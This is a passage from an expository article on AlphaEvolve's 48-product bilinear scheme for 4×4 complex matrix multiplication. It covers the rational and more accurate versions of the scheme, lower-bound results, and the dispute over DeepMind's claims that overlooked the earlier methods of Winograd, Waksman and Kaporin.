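V⁻¹ and V cancel in the middle, so multiplying A′B′ by U⁻¹ on the left and W on the right gives AB. A 48-product scheme applied to A′ and B′ can therefore be used to compute AB. The entries of A′ are combinations of entries of A, and those of B′ are combinations of entries of B, so writing the scheme in terms of A and B gives another bilinear scheme with 48 products but different constants.

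Such a change can also put complex numbers into a scheme that doesn't need them. Dumas and colleagues show this with Strassen's scheme. Multiply the second row of A by −i at the start and the second row of the answer by i at the end. The first product, (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), becomes

$$(a_{11}-i\,a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})$$

The new scheme is correct and appears to require complex arithmetic, but undoing the change restores Strassen's constants 1, −1 and 0. The question was whether AlphaEvolve's scheme could also be converted to a rational one, and if so, which U, V and W would do it.

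The scheme's symmetries made the search manageable. Some changes of basis only rearrange the 48 products. Dumas and colleagues used a group of 32 such symmetries, which divides the products into a family of 16 and a family of 32. Applying the symmetries to any one product in a family gives all the others. They therefore only needed a change of basis that made one product from each family rational, along with four symmetries that generate the group. They found one in which W leaves everything unchanged and the entries of U and V are 0, ±1 or ±i.

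One product of the resulting scheme is

$$(a_{12}+a_{22}-a_{32}+a_{42})(b_{41}-b_{21})$$

which enters c₁₁, c₁₃, c₃₁ and c₃₃ with a weight of ½ or −½. Other products are much longer, with up to 16 entries in a factor. All the denominators in the scheme are powers of 2, so it works over every ring in which one can divide by 2, commutative or not. It doesn't work modulo 2, where AlphaTensor had already found a scheme with 47 products.

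### A general test and an earlier scheme

Dumas and colleagues found their change of basis partly by educated guesses. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, replaced the guessing with a test. Each product in a scheme has three 4×4 tables of constants, one each for A, B and C. Multiply the three tables together and call the result M. A change of basis turns M into XMX⁻¹, with the same X for all 48 products. If some X makes all of these matrices real, then S = X̄⁻¹X satisfies

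$$SM=\overline{M}S$$

for every product, where the bar means replacing i by −i. These are linear equations in the entries of S, which a computer can solve. If they have no suitable solution, no change of basis makes the scheme real. If they do, the solution leads to X, and the same procedure gives the other two matrices. Applied to AlphaEvolve's scheme, the method recovers the rational version. Moran and colleagues also prove that no change of basis gives a version with only integer constants, so the fractions cannot be removed in this way.

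Igor Kaporin published a complex scheme with 48 products in *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* in November 2024, six months before DeepMind's announcement. Using the same test, Moran and colleagues prove that Kaporin's scheme, unlike AlphaEvolve's, has no real version. Therefore, neither scheme can be turned into the other by a change of basis.

Kaporin's scheme already had rank 48 over the complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve's was not the first, although both the white paper and Epoch AI say it was. The white paper's table of earlier records gave 49, which was out of date for complex matrices. Dumas and colleagues mention Kaporin's "previous similar result" in a footnote.

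### A more accurate version

Every change of basis gives a correct scheme, but some of these schemes are less accurate on a computer, which rounds after each operation. A scheme that adds and subtracts large intermediate values can magnify the rounding errors. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (March 2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic searched these schemes for the one that magnifies errors least, then for an equally accurate one with more zeros among its constants.

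They compare schemes by how fast a bound on the largest error in the answer grows with N. When the size of each input matrix is measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the bound grows as N^2.772 for Strassen's scheme and N^2.628 for the first rational 48-product scheme. The new version reduces this to N^2.335, the lowest known for any method whose operation count grows more slowly than the schoolbook N^3. When size is measured by the largest entry instead, Strassen's scheme remains slightly better, with an exponent of 3.585 against 3.605. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods. As first written out, it took 284 operations besides the 48 products.

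### Whether 47 is possible

Nobody has found a bilinear scheme with 47 products for real or complex 4×4 matrices. In early November 2026, the University of Lille catalogue still listed 48 as the best known rank. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but nobody has proved whether it is.

Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, studied a version of the rational scheme from a family that Li, Wang and Hu had constructed. Any scheme with fewer products must replace at least 13 of this version's 48 products. The kind of search that Wood used for commutative schemes, which rewrites two products at a time, cannot start from this version because it needs two products that share a factor, up to a constant, and there is no such pair. A search would first have to add products and later remove more than it had added.

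Agarwal applied the same analysis to the older record, two levels of Strassen's algorithm, and found that any 48-product scheme must differ from it in at least nine of the 49 products. These results limit where a shorter scheme can be found, but they don't rule one out.

The 48-product scheme never competed with the best known methods for very large matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of N that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply N×N matrices grows. By 2025 researchers had proved that ω is below 2.3714, though the methods behind that bound are faster in practice only at astronomical sizes. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 9/4 for complex matrices on 2 October 2026, and on 24 November released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every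 field. Several mathematicians have since derived the upper bound in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) includes an explicit algorithm. OpenAI also formalised the equality in the proof checker Lean, for computations without division. These results don't settle the 4×4 case, because the November preprint's lower bound for every fixed size, N^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, is only 12 for N = 4.

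## How the precedents were raised and how DeepMind answered

The dispute was mainly about two sentences in the white paper. At launch, Google DeepMind wrote that designing an algorithm "with fewer than 49 multiplications over any field with characteristic 0" had been an open problem for 56 years. In the next sentence, it described AlphaEvolve as the first method to find an algorithm with 48 multiplications for complex 4×4 matrices.

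Taken literally, both sentences are false. A *field* is a commutative ring in which one can divide by anything except 0, so Winograd's method works over every field and Waksman's over every field of characteristic 0. On that reading, Winograd solved the problem in 1968, a year before the 56 years began, and Waksman improved the solution in 1970.

The word "any" caused a further misunderstanding because it can mean "even one" or "every". At least one reader on the forum Hacker News thought DeepMind was claiming a scheme for every field of characteristic 0. AlphaEvolve's scheme contains i, so using it even on real matrices required complex arithmetic until Dumas and colleagues published their rational version in June.

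### The objections and Novikov's reply

Criticism soon appeared on Hacker News and Mastodon. Fredrik Johansson, who maintains the number theory library FLINT, pointed out that Waksman's method multiplies complex 4×4 matrices with 46 multiplications. He said the claim was sloppy work by both DeepMind and the journal Nature, which had reported on AlphaEvolve on launch day. A user named wbhart added that Waksman's method is also useful for large matrices, because it can serve as the last step of a recursion that uses Strassen's method. For 64×64 matrices, wbhart noted, this combination needs fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's scheme alone.

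Alexander Novikov, the first author of the white paper, replied that the team had known about Winograd's scheme, but that it cannot be applied recursively and does not give a rank-48 decomposition of the matrix multiplication tensor. Novikov also pointed to the University of Lille's public catalogue of such decompositions, where the record for 4×4 matrices had been 49. The catalogue now credits the original 48-product algorithm to AlphaEvolve.

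Novikov was right on both points but misidentified the obstacle to recursion. The obstacle is the term in which an entry of B comes before an entry of A. Novikov instead named the column correction, which is easy to repair.

The reply explains why the result was interesting, but it doesn't justify the launch wording, which was about the number of multiplications. One objection was that good scholarship still required DeepMind to mention the earlier work. Novikov's answer makes that objection harder to dismiss, since a team that knew of Winograd's method could have mentioned it in a sentence.

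Another commenter thought that the rank-48 decomposition was probably new, and that something had gone wrong when DeepMind summarised it for lay readers. That may be true of the blog post, but the two disputed sentences come from the technical part of the white paper, in a passage about tensor decompositions. A specialist could guess from the context that "algorithm" meant a bilinear scheme, but DeepMind didn't state this in either sentence.

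### The revised white paper

The next known version of the white paper is dated 16 May, two days after the launch. In it, Google DeepMind rewrote the passage in terms of rank:

| Subject | Launch version | Version of 16 May |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's algorithm applied twice | "49 multiplications" | "rank (number of scalar multiplications) equal to 49" |
| AlphaTensor's scheme modulo 2 | "47 multiplications" | "rank 47" |
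| The open problem | "fewer than 49 multiplications" | "rank less than 49" |
| AlphaEvolve's scheme | "using 48 multiplications" | "a rank-48 algorithm" |

In footnote 3, now attached to the sentence about the open problem, DeepMind acknowledges that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but adds that they "do not correspond to decompositions of the matrix multiplication tensor" and cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

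The footnote was almost certainly added later. It is missing from a reader's 14 May quotation of the passage. That alone is weak evidence, because people often drop footnotes when they copy text, but this footnote would also have contradicted the original sentence. Its content and timing suggest that DeepMind was responding to the critics.

The footnote doesn't name Winograd or Waksman, and neither appears in the 119-entry reference list. Strassen's paper moved from number 92 to number 94 between the two versions, so DeepMind did add to the list. But the list is alphabetical, and those additions came before Strassen, whereas Waksman and Winograd would come after. DeepMind does cite concurrent work in an appendix note by Kauers and Wood, who had also found a scheme with 90 products for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix.

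The footnote refers to methods that work for real and complex matrices, the best of which needs only 46 multiplications. But it gives no names or numbers, so it was easy to misread. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, one participant quoted it and concluded that 48 was the lowest count for real and complex matrices. The participant thought the exception was AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method, which works only modulo 2.

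### What the revision left unchanged

The revision didn't extend to the abstract. In the version of 16 May, Google DeepMind described a procedure for multiplying complex 4×4 matrices with "48 scalar multiplications" as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" after 56 years. The introduction also still presented the 48 multiplications as an improvement on Strassen, without mentioning rank. On 16 June, Google DeepMind posted the paper on a preprint server with the same claim in the abstract.

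Google DeepMind's blog post similarly described Strassen's algorithm as "previously known as the best in this setting", and readers quoted those words on launch day.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "this setting" means. The only setting either sentence mentions is multiplying complex 4×4 matrices, and Strassen's 49 was never the best count for that. If the phrase means bilinear schemes, Strassen's 49 was the accepted record, although Kaporin had already beaten it. A reader of the blog post could hardly have inferred the second meaning, because the post doesn't mention rank, tensor decompositions or recursion.

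John May discussed the white paper the following week and judged that the result was real and that DeepMind had mostly described it carefully. But May objected to the sentence about the open problem, quoting the revised version with "rank less than 49". May thought it still gave the impression that AlphaEvolve had found the method that uses the fewest multiplications to multiply 4×4 matrices over a field.

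On its own, the revised sentence doesn't make that claim, because Winograd's and Waksman's methods don't establish a rank below 49. But two sentences earlier, DeepMind added the definition "rank (number of scalar multiplications)". A reader who accepts it will take "rank less than 49" to mean "fewer than 49 multiplications", which is the original error. Footnote 3 contradicts the definition, because it acknowledges algorithms whose number of multiplications is not the rank of any decomposition.

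A participant in *New 4x4 algorithm found* objected to the term "scalar multiplications" for a different reason and called the abstract's claim "at best misleading". AlphaEvolve's scheme contains constants such as ½, i/2 and (1 + i)/2. The standard count ignores multiplications by these constants, but if the matrix entries are single complex numbers, each of these multiplications can take as much computation as any other.

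The participant then found a way to avoid most of these multiplications by constants. Doubling all the constants turns them into numbers such as 1, i and 1 + i, and multiplying by these takes only additions, sign changes and swaps of real and imaginary parts. Each of the 48 terms contains three constants, so the answer comes out 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 times too large. Multiplying its 16 entries by ⅛ corrects this and brings the total to 48 + 16 = 64 multiplications, as many as the schoolbook method uses.

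This rule is stricter than the one specialists use, and the participant accepted the claim for block matrices. But the rule favors the older methods, because Winograd's and Rosowski's formulas contain no constants except 1 and −1 and so still take 48 and 46 multiplications. For the task the abstract describes, AlphaEvolve's scheme therefore needs more multiplications than either under this rule, whereas under the usual one it ties with Winograd's.

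Adding the word "non-commutative" would have prevented most of the confusion, because it excludes Winograd's and Waksman's methods without any need to explain tensors. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic use it to describe AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*.

### Nature's news report

Johansson's criticism of Nature concerned Elizabeth Gibney's report of 14 May, which Scientific American reprinted as *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Gibney wrote that, according to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply matrices that is "in some cases" faster than "the fastest-known method", which Strassen developed in 1969.

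The report gives neither 48 nor 49, so it doesn't repeat the false statement about an open problem. But Strassen's method was not the fastest known. Winograd's and Waksman's methods take fewer multiplications for complex 4×4 matrices, and methods with a lower exponent had long been known for very large matrices. It is also doubtful that AlphaEvolve's scheme is "faster", because it needs many extra additions.

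Gibney quoted three researchers from outside DeepMind, none of whom commented on the 4×4 result. Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light called the paper "quite spectacular", while Huan Sun of Ohio State University advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" until more people had tested the system. The reprint in Scientific American doesn't mention Winograd or Waksman and has no correction.

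### Whether AlphaEvolve retrieved a known method

The precedents also led people to suspect that AlphaEvolve's language models had reproduced a published method from their training data. One commenter on Hacker News wanted DeepMind to show the training data and prove that the answers weren't in it. Another searched Google for "4x4 matrices multiplication 48" and found a 2019 answer on Mathematics Stack Exchange that gave this count and linked to a doctoral thesis. The distinction between the two kinds of method was also easy to find, since the blog post *Matrix multiplication update* had listed Winograd's 48 next to the best known rank of 49.

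Recalling Winograd's method would not have helped AlphaEvolve, however, because the scoring code accepted only bilinear schemes. In bilinear form, Winograd's method has the same 64 products as the schoolbook method.

The models could have retrieved the result only if they had memorized a bilinear scheme with 48 products. The Lille catalogue had none, which is some evidence that there was nothing to retrieve, but Novikov still cited 49 as the record after Kaporin had published a scheme with 48. Kaporin's scheme is the most plausible candidate for retrieval. However, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan proved that it is not related to AlphaEvolve's by a change of basis, which counts against it.

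The search program gives more direct evidence against memorisation. A memorised scheme would have had to enter through the code. The changes that Google DeepMind printed alter how the program searches, but they don't add a table of constants containing a finished scheme.

AlphaEvolve's results for other matrix sizes also make it less likely that it retrieved the algorithm from earlier work. Google DeepMind tested 54 sizes and reported that AlphaEvolve matched the lowest known number of multiplications for 38 of them and beat it for 14. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, it reduced the number from 93 to 90. DeepMind's list of earlier records was incomplete, but AlphaEvolve is unlikely to have retrieved all 14 improvements.

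DeepMind also ran AlphaEvolve without its evolutionary part, giving the models the same starting program every time and never showing them their earlier attempts. This version did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication. Models that already knew the schemes should have been able to produce them from the starting program alone. But the published comparison averages over all the sizes tested, so it is weak evidence about the 4×4 case.

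The models probably did draw on published work for their search techniques. They replaced the program's optimiser, the routine that adjusts the constants, with a common variant called AdamW, and made some settings rise and fall in cycles. Both techniques, like the added noise, are familiar from neural network training. DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with "several original ideas", but the printed program looks more like a new combination of known techniques.
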